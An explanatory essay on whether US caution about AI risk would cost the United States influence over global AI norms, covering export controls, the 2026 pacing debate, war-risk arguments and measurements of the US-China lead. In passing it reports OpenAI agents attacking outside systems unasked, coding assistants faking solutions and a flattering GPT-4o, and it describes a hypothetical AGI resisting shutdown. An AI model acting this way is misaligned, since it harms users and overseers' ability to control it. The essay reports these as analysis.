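# Would US caution about AI risk cost the United States influence over the world's AI norms and ideas?

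## The argument and the people who make it

American and Chinese companies build almost all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, called frontier models. The two countries compete over chips, models and foreign customers. They also compete over norms, which are shared expectations about how people should build and use AI, whether or not they are written into law. Norms cover, for example, how closely police may watch a crowd with facial recognition, whether a human must approve a strike by an autonomous weapon, and what tests a company should run before it releases a model. Most countries have not settled these questions, so the leading powers can still influence the answers.

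In the United States, the dispute over how seriously to take AI risk has become partly a dispute about American influence over the world's AI norms and ideas. Caution here means any choice by the US government or US companies to move more slowly on AI, or to release, export or use less of it, in order to reduce risk. The risks include accidents, criminal misuse, loss of human control over AI systems, and a higher chance of crisis or war between states. Some officials and analysts warn that such caution would let other countries, chiefly China, decide how the world builds, uses and governs AI.

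### The chain

In its strongest form the argument has five steps.

1. Caution slows American AI or keeps it off the market. Tests, licenses and pauses take time, and a model that stays in the laboratory has no users.
2. The US lead shrinks. The lead is the number of months by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, and Chinese developers keep working while American ones wait.
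3. Other countries adopt Chinese systems. Buyers want the best product they can get at the price, and a ministry or bank that has built its software around one supplier pays heavily to switch.
4. Chinese values and technical choices spread with the systems, through what a model will say about politics, what data it keeps and what kinds of surveillance it makes easy.
5. The United States loses weight where governments and engineers write the rules, because countries that run Chinese systems have reason to back Chinese proposals.

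Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and also campaigns for caution, gives the fullest statement of the argument's later steps in its policy paper *2028* (2026). The paper describes two possible futures. In one, Washington tightens its controls on chip exports and stops Chinese laboratories from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. Democracies then hold a lead of 12 to 24 months and set the norms. In the other, Chinese firms catch up and authoritarian governments set the norms. Anthropic treats model capability as a primary driver of foreign sales, so a lead would help American models spread abroad, but it concedes that cheap, subsidized Chinese systems could win enough of the world market to make up for being weaker. The paper attributes the second future to lax export policy and does not present safety work as a cause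 of American decline. If anything, it suggests that a smaller lead would reduce caution, since it warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to skip safety measures. Anthropic therefore supports the claim that a lead brings influence over norms, but not the claim that caution would make the United States lose it.

The conclusion requires all five steps to be true, so it is weaker than any one of them. Suppose a reader gives each step an 80% chance of being true, given the steps before it. The chance that all five are true is then about one in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If any step is false, the United States could still lose influence in other ways, but caution would not be the cause by this route. The size of the effects also matters. A testing rule that shortens a six-month lead by two weeks may fit the first two steps and still not change any foreign buyer's choice.

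Some of the argument's terms are also imprecise. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated." He asks on which capabilities a country must lead, by how much and for how long, and why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and engineering talent. These questions matter most for the middle steps of the argument. A country whose models trail on the hardest mathematics problems can still offer a cheaper customer-service chatbot, and foreign buyers may care more about the chatbot.

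### How one could see influence over norms

The United States has influence over a norm when another country builds, uses or regulates AI differently because of something Americans did. This causal link is hard to establish, but there are at least four places to look for evidence of it. The first is treaties, resolutions and declarations, where comparing drafts with the final text can show whose wording survived. The second is technical standards, the agreed specifications to which companies build or test products, where proposals can be traced in a similar way. The third is legislation that reuses another country's definitions or thresholds. The fourth is the choice of models that people download and public bodies run.

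These measures can disagree. A government might run Chinese models on its servers, copy a European statute and vote for an American resolution in the same year. Products in use are the easiest of the four to count and the most misleading, because a count of users shows only that people adopted a system. Treating it as a measure of influence over values assumes that using a system changes people's values, which proponents of the argument still have to prove.

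Kumari (2026), writing from New Delhi in *AI slow down*, asks whether the rest of the world can have a say if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race. From that position, other countries may not become any more self-governing if American influence grows relative to China's.

### Six kinds of caution

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from the word "caution," which covers at least six different policies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes two that people often merge. Pacing slows the growth of capability itself, for instance by limiting computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. A release delay keeps finished models from the public for longer without slowing that growth. Chinese laboratories learn from American models once these are public, so a release delay also withholds material they could learn from. The other four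 policies affect other points in the chain.

| Kind of caution | What it restrains | Where it touches the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Growth of frontier capability | Cuts into the lead directly; affects foreign adoption only through the lead |
| Release delay | Public access to finished models | Leaves the developers' own capability intact; costs foreign users for some months; gives Chinese laboratories less to copy |
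| Export limits | Sales of chips or models abroad | Aim to lengthen the lead over China; may push customers in other countries toward Chinese suppliers |
| Binding domestic rules | What US companies may build or sell | Depends on the rule: a reporting duty costs little time, a license could act as pacing; either gives other governments a text to imitate |
| Military restraint | Weapons and command systems | Hardly touches commercial models or their users; bears directly on the rules of war |
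| International commitments | Whatever the parties agree to limit | Start where the rules are written; cost part of the lead if the United States complies and China does not |

Two rows don't fit the usual picture. Limits on chip exports are a kind of caution, yet many of the people who warn most loudly against caution want more of them, because they expect such limits to widen the lead. Military restraint could strengthen or weaken American influence over norms without changing the commercial lead at all. A finding that pacing would set the United States back two months is therefore of very little use in judging an agreement on autonomous weapons.

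The standard worry about international commitments is verification. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a polemical newsletter piece, argues that no inspector could confirm Chinese compliance with an agreement to slow down, so in practice it would slow only the United States. This objection is strong for software development that can be done in secret, weaker for commitments covering activities that leave physical traces, and irrelevant to declarations whose purpose is to state a norm.

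### A shorter route from caution to lost influence

The most developed think-tank version of the worry about norms is Bill Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry*, published in April 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. It compares AI with nuclear weapons and space flight. Drexel argues that the superpowers' handling of those technologies during the Cold War won and lost them prestige, well beyond any direct military or economic return. His clearest example is the moon landing. He expects the Chinese-American rivalry over AI to similarly shape the norms of armed conflict, the power of states over their citizens, the ethics of human genetic engineering, and the handling of catastrophic risk.

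The report calls the American focus on catastrophic risk "counterproductive." Developing countries have been skeptical of American talk about existential risk, the possibility that future AI could threaten civilization's survival. Some fear that heavy safety regimes would keep them from fully using the technology, a fear similar to the resentment that countries without nuclear weapons felt toward those that had them. China has encouraged this view and can offer a more hopeful vision. Drexel adds that China's safety culture is deficient, so a loss of American influence would also make catastrophe more likely. He concludes that spreading American AI may do more for safety than limited agreements with Beijing.

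Unlike the five-step chain, this mechanism doesn't require a delay or a shrinking lead, because talk of danger is enough to put the audience off. Evidence that pacing would barely reduce the US lead would therefore not weaken it. Evidence that governments in Africa, Asia or Latin America welcome safety work, or that they choose partners on other grounds, would count against it.

The rest of the report supports the general case against caution less than its recommendations suggest. On state power, where CNAS rates both countries' influence as high and the room for cooperation as negligible, the American weakness comes from the lack of a democratic vision for AI in government and from US companies that accommodate authoritarian customers. On genetic engineering, the problem is that the two countries' values diverge. Drexel judges American policy most coherent on conflict norms, where the United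 States takes the cautious position of supporting appropriate human judgment in the use of force. The remaining domain is the only one where he attributes lost ground to too much attention to risk, and even there he wants Washington to continue its safety diplomacy, only more discreetly. His first recommendation is nonetheless to extend the lead over China more aggressively, because he expects near-equality with an uncooperative rival to set off a race to the bottom in norms.

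*The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, later made a simpler version of the argument. It warns that without American leadership China will control the global narrative. That sentence follows the CNAS summary almost clause for clause, so the two count as one argument made to two audiences.

### American policy from 2023 to 2025

By the time Drexel wrote, Washington had begun to drop the emphasis he criticized. In October 2023 President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers of the most powerful models to report large training runs and safety test results to the government. The order did not limit how capable models could be or hold back any release, so it is a weak test of the claim that caution would lose the United States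 its lead. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, directed agencies to promote exports of complete American packages of chips, models and software, and to counter Chinese influence in the bodies that write international rules. The plan made the later steps of the chain official policy, with the government seeking influence through foreign customers. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, gave the reason for hurrying. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead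 of China. So really, every month counts."

Enthusiasm for the AI race predates this administration. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing it to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 and US technology and defense circles immediately took notice. The article argues that the story of the race misrepresents China's priorities and has crowded out policy and cooperation. Companies that sell AI to the government stand to gain from this story. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that any step is false.

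### The dispute of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asks the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now, he writes, even "an extra year or two" of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

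The plan has three steps. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's; companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress; and democratic governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting training. He adds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because if they slowed more, Chinese projects, which nobody has slowed, would pull ahead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* starts from this condition.

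Under this condition, the size of the American lead limits how much extra time a slowdown can give developers for safety work. If American laboratories with a six-month lead drop to half their usual speed while Chinese ones keep theirs, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. By then, American developers have gained six months for safety work. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but gains the same six months in total. Most estimates in 2026 put the lead at roughly half a year, so the time gained would fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. A slowdown could gain that much only if the lead grew, China slowed down as well, or Chinese progress already depended on American progress. This explains why an essay about slowing down also calls for tighter chip controls and action against distillation.

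Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, doubts that any lead would ever feel large enough. In Washington, she asked people who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown how big it would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She says evidence about models hardly changes the debate, because whenever a benchmark is reassuring, people raise a new worry about China's electricity, data, talent or open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If Qian is right, requiring a bigger lead sounds like a measurable condition but in practice postpones a slowdown indefinitely.

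Officials replied within a day. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us," according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, though Amodei had not asked for one. Johnson also said that if the companies wanted to slow down, "that's fine." This is hard to reconcile with his warning, because a month that American developers give up voluntarily shortens the lead as much as a month that Congress takes from them. The best defense of his position is that a company can reverse its decision in a week, while a legislature cannot. But Amodei points out that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, so voluntary action may not achieve much. In a second interview that Sunday, Johnson told NBC that he wanted strict regulation to keep AI under control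 without suffocating innovation, according to Infobae's *El presidente de la Cámara de Representantes de EEUU alertó que frenar* (2026). Two days later, he said that the companies could regulate themselves.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a middle position, saying that laboratories should answer for what they create but that the country had to stay ahead of China. Trump told CBS News he wanted to keep the American lead "because who wins AI wins," but acknowledged that "we can put guardrails" on the technology. He later rejected Amodei's call for new guardrails and dismissed the existential warnings as "a hoax," according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). All three men were arguing about the lead, and in these remarks none of them explained how it would affect other countries' norms.

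Other critics came from the opposite side. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race produces bad outcomes but asks why the industry should police itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race.

The two American camps looked much alike from Beijing. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) collected reactions for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that American officials wanted to preserve technological hegemony and that the companies wanted everyone else to slow down "while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for AI companies that had invested heavily but not yet gained an overwhelming advantage.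 A Foreign Ministry spokesman condemned fear-mongering and vicious competition, and called for open and inclusive development of AI "for good and for all."

That last phrase is the hopeful message that Drexel expected China to offer developing countries. The rest of the reaction fits his account less well. The experts Qi quotes attack the American refusal to slow down as readily as the proposal to slow down, and Qi describes Amodei's essay, with its demands on chips and distillation, as an effort to safeguard the American lead. This suggests that a bolder American posture would not have spared the United States the charge of hegemony. However, state media report what Beijing wants others to think, so their coverage is weak evidence of what officials in Nairobi or Jakarta thought of the dispute.

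### Two postures in one country

By the end of October 2026, the US government and the leading US companies held different positions. The government opposed any mandatory slowdown but took some other precautions. It had restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China since 2022, and in early August it introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before release. The review's scope and requirements were still unclear when Axadle's *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings* described it. At a summit in Washington in late September, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed to a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, but the agreement did not commit either side to a slowdown.

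The companies had gone further, though more in their statements than in their actions. Anthropic committed itself to admitting the outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI pledged similar measures. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to pace the technology. Outside researchers had meanwhile begun to dispute the premise that the United States would lose much by slowing down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argued on 29 October that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's computing power for AI, which slower research would not give away.

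## Whether going slower makes conflict less likely

Supporters of a slower pace hope to prevent several harms, including war between states competing over AI. If slowing down does not make war less likely, the United States would be risking influence for a smaller benefit than supporters promise. Most research on the question concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of intellectual work. Researchers define AGI differently and disagree about when it will arrive.

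In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to the US Senate, Jim Mitre (2025) listed the ways AGI could threaten national security. Mitre directs research on global risks at RAND, a US research organization, and had drawn up the list with his colleague Joel Predd.

1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give its first owner a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to strike back.
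2. Systemic shifts: countries that adopt AGI well could gain power over countries that adopt it badly, whoever invents it.
3. Empowered nonexperts: AGI could coach people without training through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
4. Artificial entities: an AGI might act on its own in the world, against its makers' intentions, and resist being turned off.
5. Instability: the race to build AGI might itself set off a conflict, because states act on what they believe their rivals can do.

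In a talk that June, Mitre warned that progress on one of these problems can make another worse, according to SMA's summary, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). A government that hurries to get a wonder weapon first gives its rivals a reason to hurry too, or to attack. A company that publishes its model shows foreign governments what the model can do, but also makes it available to terrorists. Slower development would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI systems, but a rival might use that time to get ahead. Stability is central to a later paper by Predd, Baker and colleagues, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), which argues that competing powers need enough stability between them before anyone can build a world in which people keep meaningful agency alongside AI.

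### The case for speed

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* over whether that stability requires a slower or faster race. RAND and Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania center for international affairs, commissioned their papers and published them together in September 2025.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for speed, starting from the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis analyzed in 1978. A state that arms to protect itself can make other states less safe, because they cannot tell whether it means to defend or attack. They assume the worst and arm too. A state that expects to fall behind may then find it rational to strike early.

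Kreps argues that this spiral comes more from uncertainty about the other side's capabilities, intentions and limits than from the power of the weapons. AI makes the uncertainty worse because analysts can't count datasets or lines of private code the way they count missiles in a satellite photograph, and the companies that write the code set their own timetables. She concludes that the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone," the years in which everyone expects very powerful AI and nobody knows who is close to it. A faster race would shorten those years. If rivals could also watch one another's progress, they would misjudge each other less often.

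She also expects that once AGI exists, governments will use it to predict the consequences of their own decisions, such as how a blockade would affect an opponent's domestic politics or whether a proxy war would spread. If rival governments ran their own systems but agreed on common test assumptions and output formats, their forecasts might partly converge, and each would be less likely to misread the other.

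Much of this depends on two assumptions that Kreps states. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, though she thinks systems with some of its properties may come sooner. She also assumes moderate transparency, meaning that governments and competing companies can see evaluation results, the scale of training and the computing power in use, while model designs and training data stay secret. She admits that this transparency is hard to secure, since a state that discloses such information while its rival hides it may put itself at a disadvantage.

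The first assumption weakens her conclusion. If AGI is 15 to 30 years away, a one-year slowdown lengthens the dangerous period by only 3 to 7 percent. Her reasoning is therefore a much stronger objection to decades of drift than to the one- or two-year slowdown Amodei wants. She also compares a fast, visible race with a slow, murky one, but doesn't consider a slow, visible one. Her argument depends mostly on visibility, which a government could require at any speed.

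Another problem is that her historical example suggests the arrival of AGI would not end the ambiguity. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The United States had the atomic bomb throughout that period and the Soviet Union had it from 1949, so most of those crises came after both countries had the decisive weapon.

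### The case against unbridled competition

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replies in the same volume that the competition is the danger. He expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Companies gain from being first and safe AI is hard to build, so a company under pressure saves time on safety. Building safe AI is hard because developers train models on more data than people can review, don't understand well how the finished models work, and use trial-and-error training that can reward a model for looking successful.

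Brundage offers three kinds of evidence:

- The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said that the company might relax its safeguards if others did.
- Companies' own reports on new models described outside testing that lasted from a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a finished model back for many months.
- RAND researchers found the leading companies years away from being able to stop skilled state hackers, although the same companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years.

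He considers a benign explanation for the testing evidence, that companies may have become better at testing. He answers that they would then have fixed more of the known faults before release. Yet OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, he points out, and people reported coding assistants faking solutions. These two examples do not settle the matter. Both concern consumer products, so connecting them to a war requires an inference about what the same habits would do in more dangerous systems.

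He describes four kinds of crisis. In a "flash war," automated systems on two sides react to each other faster than any leader can intervene, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. In a preemptive war, a state attacks a rival because it believes the rival will soon have AI that can cancel the attacker's nuclear deterrent. The third is a catastrophic attack in which terrorists or a state use AI, and the fourth is a loss of human control over an advanced system. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers, which was a small instance of the fourth kind. The incident supports his view that fast-moving companies can lose control of their systems, but it did not bring states into conflict.

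Brundage recommends common standards for AI safety and security, with ways to check compliance and rewards for taking part, rather than the United States slowing down alone. He expects the disadvantages of being much more cautious than other states to become "intolerable." He thinks the United States and China could agree on human oversight of AI, on protecting the strongest models from theft, and on keeping AI from helping people make biological and chemical weapons. Governments could enforce the standards by making access to advanced chips conditional on inspection and, in extreme cases, by threatening sanctions or force.

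So his argument supports a unilateral American pause less than it may appear to. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not, they could end up in the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic warns about.

### What a lead would be worth in a war

The fear that whoever builds AGI first could dominate everyone else makes both a race and a preemptive attack look rational. James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks this fear is exaggerated. He cites Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry*, the CNAS report on AI and norms, as an example of the claim that AI will change war more than nuclear weapons did.

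Fearon argues that nuclear weapons matter because they let a state destroy another's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. AGI would undo this only if it enabled either a first strike that removed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense.

A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, on the first attempt, with no realistic rehearsal. The target could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and move its launchers at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that agents had smuggled into a harbor. So Fearon sees little reason for an intensive arms race over the first two problems on Mitre and Predd's list. He worries more about the third, because AGI could put biological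 weapons within reach of small groups. The United States and China have a common interest in preventing that.

This argument makes caution less risky militarily. If being second would not expose the United States to conquest or easy blackmail, the country can accept some delay. The argument is much less relevant to influence over norms, which a country could lose through commerce and prestige even while it was safe from attack.

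Fearon's case is weakest where change comes faster than governments can adapt. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. Missile submarines deter because enemies cannot find them. If sensing advanced that fast, a navy's newest class of submarines could be out of date before the last boat was first deployed. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, and Fearon lists possible responses, such as stationing submarines in large lakes, but these take years to put in place. Fearon himself finds it plausible that a shorter timeline would be more destabilizing, because it would raise the risk of panicked responses. This is a better argument for going slower than any claim that AGI would win a war outright.

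Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, leaders may think otherwise. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, studies preventive attacks, in which a state strikes to stop a rival from growing stronger. For the AI race to cause such an attack, a leader would have to want one and decide it was worth the risk. Mueller argues that both depend more on what leaders believe about AGI than on the true rate of progress. A state might bomb a data center to prevent a breakthrough that was never going to happen.

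A US slowdown would give leaders in Beijing who feared a decisive American victory less reason to act in haste, but it would give leaders in Washington more reason to fear that China was catching up. The net effect depends on which government is more inclined to strike, and nobody has good evidence on that. Mueller adds that China may be content to follow closely and copy, in which case it would destroy its own source of ideas by attacking American laboratories.

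He also doubts that restraint would reassure a suspicious rival very much, since foreign governments tend to notice whatever fits their existing view. The Chinese commentary on Amodei's essay fits this pattern, since it treated a proposal to slow down as a plan to protect American hegemony. Mueller recommends an easier step, which is for the leader in the race to avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its power. Trump's remark that "who wins AI wins" is an example of such exaggeration.

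### What 2025 and 2026 showed

Events since the volume appeared allow a partial test of Kreps's assumptions. Outsiders can follow the progress of released models quite well. Epoch AI, a research group, compares models on a common index and finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The US and Chinese governments can make the same comparison.

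They see less of what the companies have not released. A company typically uses its most capable system internally for weeks or months before releasing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). A later revision of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says that Anthropic appears to have done this with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI with GPT-5.5. A gap measured from release dates can therefore mislead. If American companies hold their models back three months longer than Chinese companies do, a seven-month gap between public releases is a ten-month gap between the laboratories.

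When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a model that performed at gold-medal level on a leading mathematics competition, and planned to keep that model internal for months. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) uses this case to argue that American policymakers are "flying blind" about the country's strongest systems. Beijing presumably knows even less, unless its spying has succeeded. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that outsiders may find it especially difficult to judge what the best unreleased models can do, and therefore how much damage their theft could cause.

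Competition can either reduce this secrecy or increase it. The rush to market that Brundage criticizes left less time for testing, but it also let the public see new models sooner. The incentive reverses once a model can do AI research, because a company that sells such a model also speeds up its competitors. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 researchers clearly addressed this point. Half of them expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and only a fifth expected public release. These are guesses from a small group, and some participants thought that leaks, boasting and the need for revenue would work against secrecy. Still, if the half who expected secrecy are right, a faster race would make AI development less visible, and Kreps could not have both the speed and the visibility she wants.

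Her reasoning also counts more against a release delay than against pacing, because a release delay adds to the ambiguity she fears. Pacing hides nothing, and Amodei's version would let outside evaluators in. Disclosure could repair much of the harm from a release delay, but the law does not yet guarantee disclosure. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find that unclear boundaries between "research" and "deployment" let companies run working internal systems without meeting rules meant for them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that companies regularly report how far AI has automated their own research, which would give governments early warning of a jump in capability.

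Rapid progress does not seem to have made the strategic picture clearer. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders for a February 2026 paper, after three years of very fast improvement in AI. None of the leaders expressed confidence that they could predict the future or knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, said decision-makers heard both that AI would end the human race and that it could not add four-digit numbers. Another expert said officials had plenty of information but did not believe it at "a visceral" level. One technical reason for the confusion, according to the paper, is that newer models perform better when they spend more computing power on a problem, so a test that uses little computing power can miss what they can do with more.

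OpenAI chose the people it interviewed, and the paper calls on companies like OpenAI to supply the missing knowledge, so it is not a neutral survey. Its findings also don't refute Kreps, who promises clarity only when AGI arrives. But they do count against the idea that faster progress makes officials understand AI sooner, when officials may simply need time.

The second half of her argument also looks doubtful. Pruet and colleagues note that AI has recently matched expert forecasters on some world events. But Fearon objects that leaders would most want forecasts of unprecedented events, such as whether a particular war would turn nuclear, and could hardly tell a good forecast of such an event from a misleading one. If two rival governments trusted the same wrong forecast, their agreement would not protect them.

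### An "AI cartel"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, look for a way to make competition safer without slowing it. They argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost the same and it is used throughout the economy, so inspectors could not check an agreement without seeing commercial and military secrets. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's army, but to check a widely used AI model they might need to see its training data, its algorithms and how the armed forces use it.

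Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose rules that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI without restricting the technology itself. A small group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel," would agree to these rules. Members might put a verifiable digital mark in every military model, run such models on special chips, develop them on separate networks, or require their outputs to come with explanations a person can follow. Countries that wanted advanced military AI from the members would have to accept the same rules.

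The proposal has a precedent in rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack, and kept the launchers above ground so they could carry larger payloads. Observers could then tell the two apart, although nobody had planned this as arms control.

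Companies might join for money. Vaynman and Volpe point out that certified wood sells at a higher price, and that American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year. An AI company that wanted government contracts would have a similar financial incentive.

Only leaders can practice this form of caution, because it requires having something that outsiders want, which a country that had fallen far behind would not have. The members give up some secrecy and flexibility in their weapons, but they can keep improving commercial models at full speed. In return, they write the rules that everyone else must meet, which gives them direct influence over norms.

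Vaynman and Volpe set three demanding conditions: cheating must bring only a small, brief advantage, the first state to reach AGI must not be able to eliminate its rivals, and compliance must not expose company secrets. Fearon's analysis makes the second condition more believable. The first is doubtful for software, since a government could secretly run an unmarked copy of a model. Excluded countries may also object. India stayed outside the nuclear suppliers' trading rules until 2008, and a club of AI powers could revive the resentment that Drexel reports among developing countries.

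How easily governments can control AI affects every plan of this type. The cartel proposal says that AI lacks the choke points that made other technologies controllable, and it cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's progress despite American chip restrictions. Brundage says that a few firms, among them Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, still control how advanced chips are made, so governments can find out where the computing power is. Both claims can be true, because a state can know where the chips are without knowing what they compute. Brundage concedes this and hopes that special hardware will one day confirm how owners use their chips. Until it does, inspectors could more easily check the size of a country's AI effort than its purpose.

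### What each view implies for norms

If Kreps is right, the most valuable norm the United States could spread is for companies to publish their evaluations and how much computing power they have, in a form that rivals can check. American companies would have the most to disclose, so their format could become the standard. Caution would then reduce American influence mainly if it meant secrecy. A laboratory that held back its best model for a year and said nothing would alarm Beijing and give other countries no practice to copy.

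If Brundage is right, the world needs minimum standards for testing and security, and moving fast undermines them. Companies that tie their safeguards to their rivals' can lower the common standard step by step. If the United States won foreign customers by testing less, it would teach them to test less too, so its influence would grow while the norms got worse. But an American slowdown would not create the standards by itself, because China and others would have to adopt them too. Washington's strongest means of persuasion is access to advanced chips, which works only while other countries need American technology.

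## How much of the US lead caution would cost

A slowdown can reduce the influence the United States gets from its AI lead only to the extent that it shortens that lead. How much it would shorten the lead depends on how long the lead is now and on how much Chinese progress would slow if American progress did. Several groups have measured the lead, but nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on American progress, which matters at least as much.

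### Measuring the lead

Epoch AI calculated the seven-month average from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. For each day, Epoch takes the best score of any Chinese model and counts back to the last day when the leading American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

For example, in Epoch AI's 2026 data, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The best American score had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, so Kimi trailed by five months. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap jumped to nearly eight points but was still five months.

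In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 calls this a backward-looking gap. A forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers still need to match today's best American model. Policymakers mostly want the forward-looking number, but it is a forecast that depends on assumptions about chips, talent and the pace of research.

Epoch's average also covers a period when Chinese laboratories were just getting started. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Recent estimates of the lag are mostly lower. Epoch finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points. An earlier Epoch comparison found a lag of three months. These figures compare open-weight and closed models, not countries, but nearly all leading Chinese models are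 open-weight, so the two gaps are similar.

Even the four-month estimate of the US lead is less certain than it seems. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate an eight-point lead equals about seven months of progress. The two estimates differ because progress comes in jumps. A new American release widens the gap in points immediately, but the gap in months grows only as time passes without a Chinese model matching it.

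Government testers get similar results. Britain's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV. For most of 2025, it had estimated a gap of six to ten months. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and claimed that it rivaled the best American models. A joint US-UK government assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Chris McGuire in a Council on Foreign Relations interview.

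The choice of tests can change both the measured size of the gap between US and Chinese models and whether it appears to be growing. A report from CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, showed the gap widening, while the independent Artificial Analysis index showed it roughly constant. The Decoder, which compared the two, suspects CAISI of a political agenda. But Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, partly by adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, so some of the index's later movement comes from the new tests.

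All these estimates start from public releases. ChinaTalk adds two months, its author's personal estimate, because American companies keep some models internal while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. That would put the real lead at about nine months. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that tighter rules on renting chips abroad and new defenses against copying could widen the public gap to nine months. The estimates range from about three months to nine, which is a wide range compared with the few months of lead that the United States might lose in a moderate slowdown.

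### How Chinese laboratories draft

ChinaTalk calls everything a Chinese laboratory gains from being behind "drafting," after the way cyclists save effort by riding close behind one another. The laboratory can train on American models' outputs, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and buy training data months later at a fraction of the price. It can also learn from research posts, gossip and theft.

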